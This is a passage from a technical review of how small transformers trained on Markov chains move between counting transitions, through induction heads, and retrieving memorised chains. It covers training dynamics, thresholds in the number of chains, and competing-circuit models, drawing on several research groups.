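The directions used for new chains contain statistics of the context, but Yan and colleagues did not trace the circuit that writes them. An induction head is the obvious candidate. A task recognition head could also write them if its task vector can hold a full transition table.

If λ gives each pair of states its own coordinate, averaging yields the frequency of every transition in the context. The second MLP can then do bigram inference without any matching, just by taking the row for the current state and rescaling it to sum to 1.

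Gibson and colleagues tested this in a minimal network that receives the pairs directly and averages their encodings, so it cannot form an induction head. With very many training chains and a task vector of at least about C² = 100 numbers, its loss approached that of bigram inference on both training chains and new ones. With few chains, it memorised them even when the task vector was wide enough to hold the whole table, so both conditions are necessary. The same explanation covers the altered transformer mentioned earlier, which still went through all four phases without a working induction head once its residual stream was wide enough.

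The baseline transformer's residual stream has only 64 numbers, too few for 100 separate coordinates. The six-state networks of Yan and colleagues would need only 36 coordinates and have 128 numbers available, so either circuit could explain their results on new chains. An induction head needs only ten numbers in the main experiments, because it computes only the row for the current state.

### Task vectors in pretrained language models

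Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 familiar word tasks, such as translating English words into French or giving antonyms. For unfamiliar tasks, they applied an unnatural transformation to the input word or the answer.

As the number of examples increased, the internal states for familiar tasks moved towards the matching task vector, while the states for unfamiliar tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. The task vectors described familiar tasks best in the middle layers, except in Gemma-3-4B.

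The result for unfamiliar tasks is weak evidence of a separate mechanism, because these models' residual streams have up to thousands of dimensions, and unrelated directions in such large spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway. Yan and colleagues also did not intervene on the pretrained models, so they haven't shown that the predictions depend on these directions.

They also used the personas from the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements by one of three personas, then asked for another. The weight on the correct persona's task vector rose from one third to 0.95. Nobody can calculate the true posterior for such text, so the comparison with Bayesian inference is only qualitative. But the weights changed with context much as they did for the three Markov chains.

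## Training time: from counting states to counting transitions, and back to memorised chains

Checkpoints of a network saved during training show the order in which it adopts the prediction rules. Some networks learn to count transitions, which works on any chain, and then gradually return to using memorised matrices. As before, figures without a named source come from the formulas.

### From uniform guesses to transition counts

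The early stages of training are easiest to see when there is nothing to memorise. Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition matrix for every sequence and found three stages. At first the network gives every state the same probability. The loss then falls quickly to about the level of unigram inference and decreases only slightly for a long time. Finally, it falls quickly again, close to the loss of bigram inference.

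One test of whether the network counts states on the plateau is its KL divergence from each rule. During the first fall, the network moved closer to both rules, but much closer to unigram inference. During the second, it moved towards bigram inference and away from unigram inference.

The same stepwise progression appeared in a harder task, where the next state depends on the last two. A network with three attention heads per layer first guessed uniformly, then used counts of single states, then pairs, then triples. Networks with one head per layer did not progress beyond pairs.

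Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram plateau helps a network learn to count transitions or only delays it. They trained networks on different kinds of chains, ranging from ones where state counts give the best possible prediction to ones where they are no better than a uniform guess. Two-state chains with no unigram signal spend half their time in each state, as the staying and switching chains do. Networks trained on chains without this signal learned to count transitions much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that learning to count states delays learning to count transitions.

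They also worked out a possible mechanism in a minimal model. The model has a list of weights for how far back the first layer attends, and a matrix for which states the second layer matches with each other. All the weights start equal. The first training step pushes the second layer towards matching identical states, changing those matrix entries about four times as much as the others. But it pushes the first layer towards the current position, which doesn't help count transitions. The previous position becomes dominant only at the second step.

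While the second layer is nearly uniform, a first layer that favours the current position makes the model count states. A second layer that learns slowly therefore delays the first layer's learning, and the model uses unigram inference in the meantime. However, the minimal model spent little or no time on the unigram plateau in training, so the calculation doesn't fully explain why transformers stay there so long.

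The calculation also predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would give more weight to positions one, three, five and so on tokens back, although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second fall.

### A drop near step 600, then a slow return

In the main experiments of Park and colleagues, a network trained on a fixed set of 64 or 128 chains switches to bigram inference at around step 600, after seeing about 77,000 sequences, less than 1% of the full run. As it switches, its error falls on both training chains and new chains. The timing hardly depends on the number of chains, provided there are enough for bigram inference to appear at all.

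After about step 1,000, the fitted weight of bigram retrieval slowly rises in the network trained on 64 chains, while that of bigram inference falls. The error on training chains keeps falling because retrieval works better on them, but the error on new chains rises.

With 400 tokens of context, a complete switch to retrieval lowers the error on training chains by about 0.1 nats but raises it on new chains by 0.5 nats or more. Someone watching only the training loss would see a modest improvement and miss that the network was getting worse at predicting new chains.

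This is the transience mentioned earlier. Park and colleagues compare it with a 2023 result from Singh and colleagues, in which in-context accuracy fell while the training loss was still slowly improving.

On the repeated sequence 0, 1, 2, accuracy reached 100%, but later training brought it back down to one third. A network would also get one third by always choosing the same one of the three states, as unigram inference does.

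The network could reach 100% accuracy without being certain, because it always chose the most probable state. After ten repetitions, bigram inference gives the correct next state a probability of 10/19, or 53%, and each of the others 5%.

The weights change over the same period. Park and colleagues repeated their search for memorised matrix rows in the last MLP at every saved step. With four chains, the neurons began to match rows from training chains clearly better than rows from new chains once the network entered the bigram retrieval phase.

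What happens to the induction head is less clear. It could remain in the network unused, and Park and colleagues suggest looking for it in networks that have gone back to retrieval. In the attention maps of their network with one head per layer, the second-layer head ended up with nearly uniform attention, so it was no longer matching states, at least on the sequence they plotted.

Gibson and colleagues trained for a million steps, about nine times as long. At intermediate numbers of chains, the loss again plateaued near unigram inference and dropped abruptly to bigram inference, and then the training loss declined slowly towards bigram retrieval.

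Not all networks go through the same stages. With few chains, the training loss flattens briefly near that of unigram retrieval and then moves gradually to that of bigram retrieval, without a bigram inference stage. With 2,048 chains, the network of Park and colleagues was still counting transitions when training ended. When they replaced the usual position encoding with a learned vector for each position, the network trained on 128 chains used unigram retrieval for a long time before either bigram rule appeared. In all their experiments, though, both bigram rules came after a unigram rule.

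### Why the drop is sudden

The return to retrieval takes tens of thousands of steps, but the induction head forms abruptly. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a network small enough to analyse. They assume an unlimited supply of chains, which makes the states interchangeable. Each block of attention weights reduces to one number, which measures how much more attention goes to an identical state than to a different one. Without the MLPs, this leaves eight free parameters, plus a learned bias for each distance between positions.

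To check the symmetry argument, they trained a version whose attention matrices could take any form. Only two attention parameters grew noticeably, the δ and β of the induction head described earlier, which set how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and the second layer to matches.

The small network's output is a weighted average of four predictions:

- the current state again, with weight w_A
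- the states averaged by the first attention layer, with weight w_B
- the states averaged by the second layer, with weight w_C
- the states averaged by the first layer and then again by the second, with weight w_D.

At the start of training both layers spread their attention evenly, so the last three predictions all match unigram inference. Repeating the current state is usually a bad guess, so training quickly brings w_A down to zero. The model is then on the unigram plateau, where the other three weights are 1/3 each and β and δ are still zero.

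To leave the plateau, the network needs both parts of the induction head, because copying the previous state into each position and looking for matches among those copies each achieve little alone. A simple calculation that replaces counts with their long-run averages therefore gives only a term proportional to the product βδ. By that calculation, the plateau would be a saddle point, where the loss stays flat if only β or δ changes and falls equally whether both become positive or both become negative.

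But trained networks consistently move towards positive values. A more careful calculation finds two weak biases in that direction:

loss ≈ loss of unigram inference − c_β β − c_δ δ

c_δ ≈ w_B F₁ / L

c_β ≈ w_C I H_L / L

#### The bias towards the previous state

F₁ measures how often a chain returns to the same state after two steps:

F₁ = ⟨Σᵢ (T²)(i, i)⟩ − 1 = (C − 1) / (C² + C)

Here (T²)(i, i) is the probability that a chain now in state i will be in state i again two steps later, and the angle brackets denote an average over random matrices. If successive states were independent, these probabilities would add up to 1. For random ten-state chains they add up to 1.08 on average, and the excess comes from states that tend to follow themselves.

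The state before the current one therefore predicts the next state slightly better than chance. A little extra attention to it lowers the loss, so δ grows. This bias acts through the prediction with weight w_B, which the finished induction head does not use, so the first half of the circuit starts to form through an effect unrelated to its later function.

The odd-distance pattern fits the same idea. The excess for a state d positions before the current one is found by replacing T² with T^(d+1). In random two-state chains, the average excess is 1/6 for d = 1, zero for d = 2 and 1/15 for d = 3. Edelman and colleagues trace their pattern to averages of this kind.

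#### The bias towards matches

The second, subtler bias is to attend slightly more to positions where the current state makes up a high share of the states so far. The first layer still averages evenly, so its output at position n contains these shares. Suppose the current state is A, and B often follows A. If position n holds a B, an A probably came just before it, which raises the share of A there by about 1/n. Attending slightly more to positions with a high share of A therefore means attending slightly more to Bs, and B is a good prediction after A.

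Adding up these contributions over the sequence gives the harmonic number

H_L = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L ≈ ln L + 0.58

The factor I measures how much the rows of the transition matrix differ from the stationary distribution:

I = ⟨Σᵢ π(i)² [Σⱼ T(i, j)² / π(j) − 1]⟩

It is zero if every row equals π, in which case there are no transitions to learn, and positive otherwise. For random ten-state chains it is about 0.07.

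#### Slow growth, then a cliff

With w_B = w_C = 1/3, the two parameters grow at the rates

dβ/ds ≈ I H_L / 3L

dδ/ds ≈ F₁ / 3L

where one unit of s is a training step with a learning rate of 1. At L = 1,024, β grows about six times as fast as δ. The second layer thus gets ahead of the first, as in the two-step calculation of Edelman and colleagues. Their minimal model had no direct bias towards the previous state, probably because its first layer can affect the output only through the second.

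Both parameters grow steadily during the plateau, but the loss hardly changes. Gibson and colleagues find that the loss drops sharply once both parameters reach about 1, which they attribute to the softmax in attention. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so equal steps in δ have very unequal effects. At position 256, raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the previous position's share of the attention from 0.4% to 1%. Raising it from 5 to 6 increases the share from 37% to 61%.

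The two layers also reinforce each other, since copying the previous state and matching against those copies each become more useful as the other improves. The sudden drop in loss therefore comes at the end of a long, steady change and doesn't depend on the network finding the right weights by chance.

### Testing the theory by removing one bias

The bias towards the previous state depends on a link between the states just before and just after the current one. Gibson and colleagues broke this link by redrawing the second-to-last state of each generated sequence. The rest of the sequence still contained the long-range statistics that the other bias depends on.

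Without its own bias, δ can grow only through its connection with β:

dδ/ds ≈ I β ln L / 3L

Since β grows in proportion to s, δ should now grow in proportion to s². In the small network, β grew linearly on both kinds of data, while δ grew linearly on the original data and quadratically on the altered data, as predicted. The induction head still formed, so the direct bias towards the previous state helps it form but isn't necessary.

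These growth laws depend on the size of the starting weights. In a less restricted network with learned embeddings and full attention matrices, larger starting weights made β grow faster, and a quadratic part appeared in the growth of δ even with the original data. With small starting weights, neither parameter followed the simple laws.

The theory also offers another explanation for the evidence that unigram inference delays learning. Two-state chains without a unigram signal have symmetric transition matrices. If the probability of staying in the same state is uniformly random, F₁ is 1/3, compared with 1/6 for ordinary random two-state chains, and I rises from about 0.07 to 0.17. Because both biases are stronger, networks trained on such chains should leave the plateau sooner even if unigram inference does not delay learning. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have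 to remove the unigram signal while keeping F₁ and I constant.

### Longer training sequences

Both biases get weaker as the training sequences get longer. β is the faster parameter, so it mostly determines when the induction head forms. Its growth rate is proportional to H_L / L, which gives a formation time of

s_form ∝ L / ln L

This applies when the network is trained only on the prediction after the last token. Ordinary autoregressive training, which both groups used for their phase maps, averages the loss over every position. Averaging H_n / n over positions n = 1 to L gives

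s_form ∝ 2L / (ln L)²

The table shows the predicted number of steps relative to L = 256.

| Training sequence length L | Loss at the last position only | Loss at every position |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4,096 | 10.7 | 7.1 |

Long sequences are less of a problem for autoregressive training because each one contains its shorter prefixes, where the bias is stronger. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the first 64 positions contribute about half of the early gradient on β. The network therefore learns to match states mainly from short contexts, although counting transitions helps most in long ones.

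The L / ln L law held in the small network and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. Gibson and colleagues then tested the second, less restricted network with different optimisers and position encodings. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss. AdamW, which is more common for transformers, also rescales each weight's gradient according to how large that gradient has recently been. A relative position bias adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two positions. A rotary encoding rotates the vectors being compared by angles that depend on their positions.

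| Optimiser | Position encoding | Formation time, loss at the last position only | Formation time, loss at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | relative bias | follows L / ln L | consistent with L / (ln L)² |
| AdamW | relative bias | still depends on L | roughly constant |
| AdamW | rotary | predicted law fails | predicted law fails |

AdamW's rescaling explains the constant training time. If longer sequences shrink every gradient by the same factor, AdamW cancels that factor by dividing each gradient by its recent size. When the loss was computed only at the last position, training time still depended somewhat on L, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to random noise in batches of 64 sequences. With a rotary encoding, no single parameter corresponds to δ, and the theory doesn't describe how attention to the previous state develops.

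Both groups used AdamW and a rotary encoding for their phase maps, so the formula can't predict how far the drop near step 600 would move if the training sequences were longer or shorter than 512 tokens. It only explains why L can affect the timing.

At a fixed batch size, doubling L doubles the number of tokens in each step. With AdamW and a relative bias, the induction head still forms in about the same number of steps, so it needs about twice as many tokens. With SGD, the number of steps also increases by a factor of 1.6, so it needs more than three times as many.

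### The same context at different training steps

Training also changes how a network responds to a context of fixed length. Given 400 tokens from a new chain, the network trained on 64 chains mostly counts states at step 200, counts transitions shortly after the drop, and matches the context to the closest memorised chain by the end of training. Park and colleagues' map of error against context length and training steps shows this as a sharp fall in the error on new chains, followed later by a rise.

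The change from counting states to counting transitions matters less at shorter context lengths. It lowers the KL divergence (with the true distribution first) by 0.26 nats at 400 tokens but by only 0.12 at 20. A test with short contexts could therefore miss much of the improvement.

The later change to retrieval has the opposite pattern on training chains. It lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats at 100 tokens but only 0.08 at 400, where counting transitions is already accurate. About a third of the total reduction from memorising 64 chains comes from the first 100 of the 512 positions. Short contexts within each training sequence thus account for a disproportionate share of the benefit of memorising during training, but memorising reduces accuracy on new chains most in long contexts.

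That incentive also depends on L. For 64 chains, retrieval's advantage over bigram inference, averaged over a whole sequence, is about 0.18 nats per token at L = 256 and 0.13 at L = 512. Longer training sequences should therefore weaken the incentive to return to memorised chains, regardless of how they affect when the induction head forms.

In the map for K = 16, by contrast, more training always lowers the error on training chains, but the error on new chains first rises and later falls. A switch from unigram retrieval to bigram retrieval could explain the fall, because bigram retrieval ends with a smaller error on new chains. Both rules rely entirely on memorised matrices, so the fall need not mean that the network has learned to handle new chains.

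## The number of chains: two thresholds, and what moves them

After 839 training steps, Park and colleagues' networks trained on few chains predict those chains well and new ones badly. As the number of training chains, K, increases, the error on new chains falls slowly, then drops abruptly at K = 64. Beyond that, it is almost the same as the error on training chains. The threshold is also 64 when each network is evaluated at its best checkpoint for new chains, so it doesn't depend on the choice of step 839.

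Gibson and colleagues put this threshold at about 94 chains. They looked for the induction head directly, counting it as formed if the share of second-layer attention going to matches, described earlier, exceeded 0.45 at any time in the first 10,000 steps. They searched for the K at which the head begins to form. The lowest error a network reached on new chains fell sharply at the same K.

The two figures are compatible, because Park and colleagues tested only powers of two and so have no results between 64 and 128 chains. The differences in setup mentioned earlier may also matter. The way they drew the selection probabilities makes 64 chains about as varied as 32 equally likely ones (measured by the inverse of the sum of squared probabilities), although they saw no interesting effect from the exact probabilities.

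Gibson and colleagues also expect an upper threshold, at several thousand chains, beyond which a network never returns to using memorised matrices. They attribute the lower threshold to learning speed and the upper one to limited capacity. Figures without a named source are calculated from the formulas and experimental settings.

### The lower threshold as a race

The induction head forms near step 600 almost regardless of the number of chains, because every sequence helps the network learn to match states. Memorising any one chain takes longer when there are more chains, because the network sees each one less often. By step 600, it has seen about 1,200 sequences from each chain if K = 64 but only 38 if K = 2,048.

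Below the threshold, the network learns unigram retrieval before the induction head has formed, and the head then fails to develop. Gibson and colleagues explain why an early lead matters with a simple equation. Suppose that the network contains two circuits, a and b, and that its prediction is a weighted average of theirs:

q = g qₐ + (1 − g) q_b

Here each q is the probability given to the state that actually came next, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that training can adjust. The loss is −log q. Its gradient changes g at a rate proportional to

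(qₐ − q_b) / q

so g moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gradient that reaches the weights of circuit a is multiplied by g/q, and the gradient for circuit b by (1 − g)/q.

Suppose a bigram inference circuit, a, has barely formed and gives the right state a probability of 0.1, no better than a uniform guess, while a half-learned unigram retrieval circuit, b, gives it 0.2. At g = 0.5, both circuits receive gradients with the same factor, 3.3. Because b predicts better, g falls. When g reaches 0.1, the factor has dropped to 0.5 for a and risen to 4.7 for b. Circuit a now learns much more slowly, even if it would have become the better predictor with equal training.

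This requires g to change faster than the circuits. If one of the circuits also forms abruptly, as the induction head does, a small difference in timing can determine which circuit the network ends up with. The equation is only an intuition, because a transformer has no single number g, and its components add vectors to the residual stream rather than averaging probabilities.

### An earlier model of the same competition

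Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, analysed such a competition in more detail for a simpler task. They generated K random vectors and gave each a fixed label, +1 or −1. Each training sequence contained 100 of these vectors with their labels, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network could memorise all K labels, or find the matching vector earlier in the sequence and read off its label. Their transformer, which had one attention layer followed by an MLP, memorised when K was well below about 10,000 and looked up the label when K was well above that.

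In a reduced version, the MLP memorises and the attention layer does the lookup, and their outputs add up. Attention has only two trainable numbers. As in the induction head, β sets how strongly it favours a match, and w sets how much the labels it finds affect the output. Early in training, with t items in the context, these grow as

dw/ds = (c₁/t)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/ds = (c₁/t) w e^β

The factor c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends only on the MLP. At the start the MLP's predictions are at chance, so c₁ is one half. Once the MLP gives the right label a probability of 99%, c₁ is 0.01 and the model learns the lookup 50 times more slowly. The lookup never develops if the MLP memorises every label perfectly first, because c₁ reaches zero. An MLP without the capacity to do that keeps c₁ positive, so the lookup eventually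 appears, even if slowly.

The lookup doesn't slow down memorising at first, because it contributes almost nothing to the output until it works. Once it works, it removes most of the loss that the MLP was learning from.

Both growth rates are also divided by t. A longer context contains more items that don't match, so a small increase in β changes the output less. All else equal, training on longer contexts should therefore delay the lookup and raise the threshold in K. The induction head theory described earlier leads to a similar prediction, but it doesn't cover the networks used to make the phase maps.

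A threshold in the number of tasks can arise without two competing circuits. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training dynamics of a single layer of linear attention on a fixed set of regression examples, each with its own task. Each independent combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate that depends on the examples. Without weight decay, if there are fewer examples than weights, some of these rates are zero, so the data never determine the corresponding combinations. More examples therefore improve generalisation by determining more of the weights. Memorising in this model means fitting individual examples, whereas the Markov chain networks are trained on new sequences at every step.

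### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Near the lower threshold, whether a network forms an induction head depends on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Very few were in between. The networks' average performance on new chains would therefore be moderately good, even though hardly any of them performed at that level.

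Nguyen and Reddy found the same split in the labelling task and credit Kirsch and colleagues with observing it earlier. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, the time needed to learn the lookup depends exponentially on the starting values of w and β, which could explain the split. Slightly different starting weights can put the lookup well ahead of the memorising circuit in one network and far behind it in another.

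### Changing the speed of each circuit

Gibson and colleagues tested the race account by changing the learning speed of one circuit at a time. To slow the induction head, they multiplied the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state by 0.1. This changed neither the network's predictions at any given weights nor the set of predictors it could represent. They trained these networks for ten times as many steps to allow for slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled.

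Unigram retrieval doesn't need the previous state, so this intervention shouldn't affect it. A check on networks with few chains confirmed that they learned unigram retrieval at the usual speed. The threshold rose much less than tenfold, which isn't surprising because the intervention slowed only one part of the induction head.

To speed up memorising, they gave the network the identity of each sequence's chain by adding a learned 64-number vector for that chain to the input of the last MLP. This raised the threshold about tenfold. In networks trained on many chains, the induction head developed at its usual speed, so this intervention too seems to have affected mainly the intended circuit.

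The second result is large, but it is weaker evidence for a race because supplying the chain's identity changes how good memorising can become as well as how soon it works. A network given the identity doesn't have to infer it from the context, so it can also predict better, especially in the first few dozen tokens.

Slowing the induction head moved the threshold without changing the loss of either ideal unigram retrieval or bigram inference, so speed must play a part in setting the threshold. The difference between the two losses could also help determine where it lies. Gibson and colleagues found that, over 256-token sequences from training chains, the loss of ideal unigram retrieval rises with K and eventually exceeds that of bigram inference, at which point bigram inference becomes the better rule.

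### The upper threshold

Above the lower threshold, a network first counts transitions and later tends to return to memorised chains. Gibson and colleagues used two methods to estimate the K at which this return stops happening.

The first measures how long the return takes. They timed the interval from the sudden drop in loss, when the induction head forms, to the moment the training loss falls below that of ideal bigram inference. A network can't get below that loss without memorising something. The interval grew with K approximately as

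Δs ∝ 1 / (K₂ − K)²

with the upper threshold K₂ at about 7,000 chains, where the time would become infinite. By this formula, the return takes three times as long at 3,500 chains as at 1,000, and more than 70 times as long at 6,300. Between 128 and 1,024 chains it increases by only a third, so the estimate of K₂ depends mostly on the networks with the most chains.

The second method counts the training chains a network has memorised. A chain counts as memorised if the network's loss on it is more than 0.001 nats per token lower than that of ideal bigram inference. The experimenters chose this margin because a network trained on an unlimited supply of chains has nothing to memorise, yet its loss still typically differs from the ideal rule's by about that much.

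The memorised share followed an S-shaped curve during training, and a fit to the curve estimates its final level. This level was below 100% from about 256 chains upwards. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

Both 7,000 and 5,000 are extrapolations. No finite run could show that a network at either value would keep counting transitions indefinitely. The training loss was still falling slowly in networks trained on many chains, so they might have memorised some of those chains later. The estimate of 5,000 required two extrapolations, first to the end of training and then to larger K.

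The second method also requires little improvement to count a chain as memorised. In 256-token sequences, ideal retrieval beats bigram inference by nearly 0.2 nats per token, but a chain can qualify when the network has gained less than 1% of that advantage. A network that has memorised half its chains by this measure may still be counting transitions most of the time.

Park and colleagues' main experiments stop below both estimates. With 2,048 chains, they saw no noticeable bigram retrieval by the end of training, but by either estimate the network should have memorised at least some chains with further training. They note that lasting bigram inference requires more chains when training is longer.

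Raventós and colleagues found stronger signs of a true limit in linear regression. When they trained a small network on K tasks, with K up to 1,024, it approached the best rule for new tasks and then moved away from it. The step at which it turned grew roughly as K^0.47, so doubling the number of tasks delayed the turn by a factor of about 1.4. With more tasks, this pattern broke and the network kept approaching this rule until training ended. Above about 2,900 tasks, the learning curves resembled those for an unlimited supply of tasks, and extending training from 500,000 to 2 million steps made little difference. The network might still turn away later, but the break in the pattern is evidence that adding tasks does more than delay the turn.

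### What limits memorising

Seven thousand ten-state transition matrices contain 630,000 free parameters, about six times the number of weights in the baseline network, so the network could store them only approximately, if at all.

Limited storage alone would not produce a threshold above which the network memorises nothing. A network with room for 500 chains could memorise half of 1,000 chains and a tenth of 5,000, so the share would shrink without reaching zero. If the network really memorises nothing above 5,000 chains, it must be leaving some of its capacity unused or using it for something else. This may be because each memorised chain helps with only one sequence in 5,000, while better counting helps with all of them.

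Gibson and colleagues propose that there is a bottleneck in the task recognition head, the circuit that averages encoded pairs of states into a task vector and uses it to retrieve a memorised row. The task vector must distinguish all K chains, and the last MLP, the decoder, must turn it into the right probabilities for the current state.

They tested this in the minimal network, which keeps only an encoder (MLP₁), the averaging step and a decoder (MLP₂). They varied the width of the task vector and the depths of both MLPs. For each design, they searched for the largest K at which the training loss fell below that of ideal bigram inference within 400,000 steps.

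| Change to the minimal network | Effect on the largest K it can memorise |
|---|---|
| Encoder (MLP₁) from one hidden layer to two | almost none |
| Decoder (MLP₂) from one hidden layer to two | from about 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Wider task vector, up to about C² = 100 numbers | roughly exponential increase |

The exponential increase with width is plausible because the number of well-separated directions in a space also grows exponentially with its dimension. However, the growth was not perfectly regular and became faster at widths above about 60 numbers. The effect of the decoder suggests that retrieving the right row is harder than encoding the pairs.

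The minimal network is a better guide to which parts of the transformer matter than to the number of chains it can handle. The last MLP in the full transformer has only one hidden layer. With a decoder of that depth, the minimal network's limit is about 100 chains, far below the 5,000 to 7,000 estimated for the transformer. The transformer's decoder has an advantage over the minimal network's because the first MLP has already processed the current state. Gibson and colleagues used two hidden layers in their standard version of the minimal network.

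The time limit also makes it hard to tell whether a decoder that fails within 400,000 steps is too small to store the chains or is only learning them slowly. Gibson and colleagues are therefore more cautious about the upper threshold, which they say is probably due to limited capacity, than about the lower one.

### Changing the network and the data

Park and colleagues redrew their phase map for several designs. The table shows how many chains each design needed before bigram inference appeared as a clear phase. The baseline network has a width of 64, with 256 neurons in each MLP.

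| Design | Chains needed |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 64 |
| Width 256 | 1,024 |
| MLPs with 16 neurons | 32 |
| MLPs with 1,024 neurons | more than 64 |
| A learned vector for each position | 256 |
| Two states instead of ten | more than 2,048 |
| One attention head, or 16 | little change |

The wider network needed 16 times as many chains. Park and colleagues kept training compute equal, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many weights, so it trained for only about 6,700 steps. It therefore had less time to return to memorised chains after learning to count transitions, which should have made bigram inference easier to observe. They conclude that wide networks learn to retrieve faster.

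The threshold of 64 chains marks a change in which method the baseline network learns first. Above 64, it first learns to count transitions and then, given enough training, memorises the chains. The threshold is therefore not a capacity limit, even though it and the number of weights both increased by a factor of 16.

The MLP results fit the race account well. MLPs store the memorised rows, while the induction head depends mainly on attention, so smaller MLPs should slow memorising more than counting. With 16 neurons, the network learned bigram inference from only 32 chains. Park and colleagues ask whether an induction head could form with fewer than 64 chains if retrieval didn't appear first, and this result suggests that it can.

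A learned vector for each position probably affects the other circuit. The baseline's rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two positions, so a single adjustment can make every position attend to the previous state. With separate position vectors, the network has to learn which position comes before each one. Park and colleagues suspect that this makes the induction head harder to form, which would raise the threshold, as slowing the head's formation did in Gibson and colleagues' experiment.

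However, with 128 chains this network did eventually learn some bigram inference, so memorising first can delay the induction head without preventing it. It makes sense that the head can form while the network uses unigram retrieval, because the network still makes errors that counting transitions could correct.

#### Chains with two states

A two-state transition matrix has two free parameters, so 2,048 of them have 4,096, about as many as 45 ten-state matrices. If the amount to memorise determines the threshold, it isn't surprising that Park and colleagues almost never saw bigram inference with two states.

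The result may not matter much for new chains. Each chain's two free numbers place it in a square, where a new chain is on average only 0.01 from the nearest of 2,048 random points. Retrieval can therefore predict new chains well, unlike with ten states, where even the nearest memorised matrix is usually a poor match. After 400 tokens, about a dozen memorised chains still fit the context roughly equally well, and their average is close to the estimate from counting. This makes the two bigram rules hard to distinguish, so the fitted weights are uncertain.

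In linear regression, Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold was higher for tasks with more numbers to memorise, whereas for Markov chains it fell when the number of states rose from two to ten. More complex tasks make both memorising and general inference harder, so their effect on the threshold may depend on which becomes harder faster. Otherwise the two studies agree. In regression, too, wider and deeper networks had higher thresholds. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold.

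#### Tokens that contain transitions

In another experiment, Park and colleagues used the same kind of Markov chains but replaced the ten state tokens with 110. One hundred of these each represented a transition, such as "from A to B", and the other ten marked the first state of a sequence. Every token after the first therefore included the previous state.

Using transition tokens removed the unigram retrieval phase. Normally, a network has to learn to copy the previous state before it can identify a chain from its transitions, so it can learn to use state counts sooner. With transition tokens, it can identify the chain by averaging over the context. Bigram retrieval is then about as easy to learn as unigram retrieval and predicts the training chains better, so unigram retrieval never has an advantage.

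### Do larger networks generalise better?

*General-purpose in-context learning by meta-learning transformers* (Kirsch et al., 2022) reported that larger networks were more likely to develop a general ability to learn from context. Park and colleagues at first found a similar effect when they trained networks of different sizes for 10,000 steps each. Only networks that were large enough and had trained on enough chains could handle new chains.

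They then compared networks at equal compute, and the minimum size disappeared. Small networks learned bigram inference with fewer chains than large ones did. They argue that larger networks had looked better only because they learn more per step, and that this also explains the result of Kirsch and colleagues.

Equal compute helps the small networks most because it gives them many more training steps. In the main experiments, a network of width 256 gets about 6,700 steps at equal compute, not very different from 10,000, while a network of width 32 gets about 430,000. For the small networks, 10,000 steps may have been too few for them to learn to count transitions.

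For the Markov task, this is good evidence that bigram inference doesn't require a large network. It is weaker evidence about Kirsch and colleagues' results, because Park and colleagues did not repeat those experiments at equal compute. Comparing networks at equal steps also measures what a larger network does with the same training data, whereas comparing them at equal compute measures what is achievable with the same amount of computation.

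### How the number of chains changes the effect of context

On new chains, K largely determines whether a longer context helps. The table describes the baseline networks of Park and colleagues.

| Number of chains | Effect of a longer context on new chains |
|---|---|
| 4 | after training, the error rises as the network settles on a wrong chain |
| 16 to 32 | in some trained networks, the error rises and then falls (early ascent) |
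| 64 | the error falls once the induction head has formed, but rises again with context late in training |
| 2,048 | once the induction head has formed, the error falls |

Early ascent can occur only at intermediate numbers of chains, because it requires the network to use bigram retrieval at short context and another rule at longer context. With four chains, retrieval is so dominant that no other rule replaces it. With 2,048, the network never noticeably uses retrieval, so it doesn't settle on a wrong chain.

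Bounded efficacy, the other documented switch, requires unigram retrieval and bigram inference in the same network. In the phase map, the regions for these two rules meet only near the lower threshold, around the time the induction head forms. This kind of switch should therefore be rare in the baseline network. It should be more common in a network with a learned vector for each position, because unigram retrieval then lasts longer and extends to more chains.

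K also changes which of these two rules is better on training chains at a given context length, because unigram retrieval needs more tokens when there are more chains. Gibson and colleagues found that at K = 128, the two rules' losses cross as the context grows. By a rough calculation, they cross at about 200 tokens for 128 chains and 700 for 2,048. At the usual test length of 400 tokens, unigram retrieval is therefore more accurate with 128 chains, while bigram inference is more accurate with 2,048.

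## What decides the competition: speed, loss, complexity and shared parts

Researchers disagree about why a network first learns to count and later returns to memorised tasks. They emphasise how complex each rule is, how quickly its circuit forms, or which parts it shares with competing rules. As before, figures without a named source come from the formulas.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference. They borrow from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains a learner's behaviour as the best adaptation to its data within its limits. In their model, the learner weighs a memorising predictor q_M against a generalising predictor q_G. For Markov chains, these would be retrieval and inference. The network's output is a weighted average of the two:

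q = w q_M + (1 − w) q_G, with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Here η is the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor after s training steps on K tasks:

η(s, K) = γ s^(1−α) Δ(K) − P(K)

Δ(K) is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. P(K) is a penalty for the memorising predictor's greater complexity.

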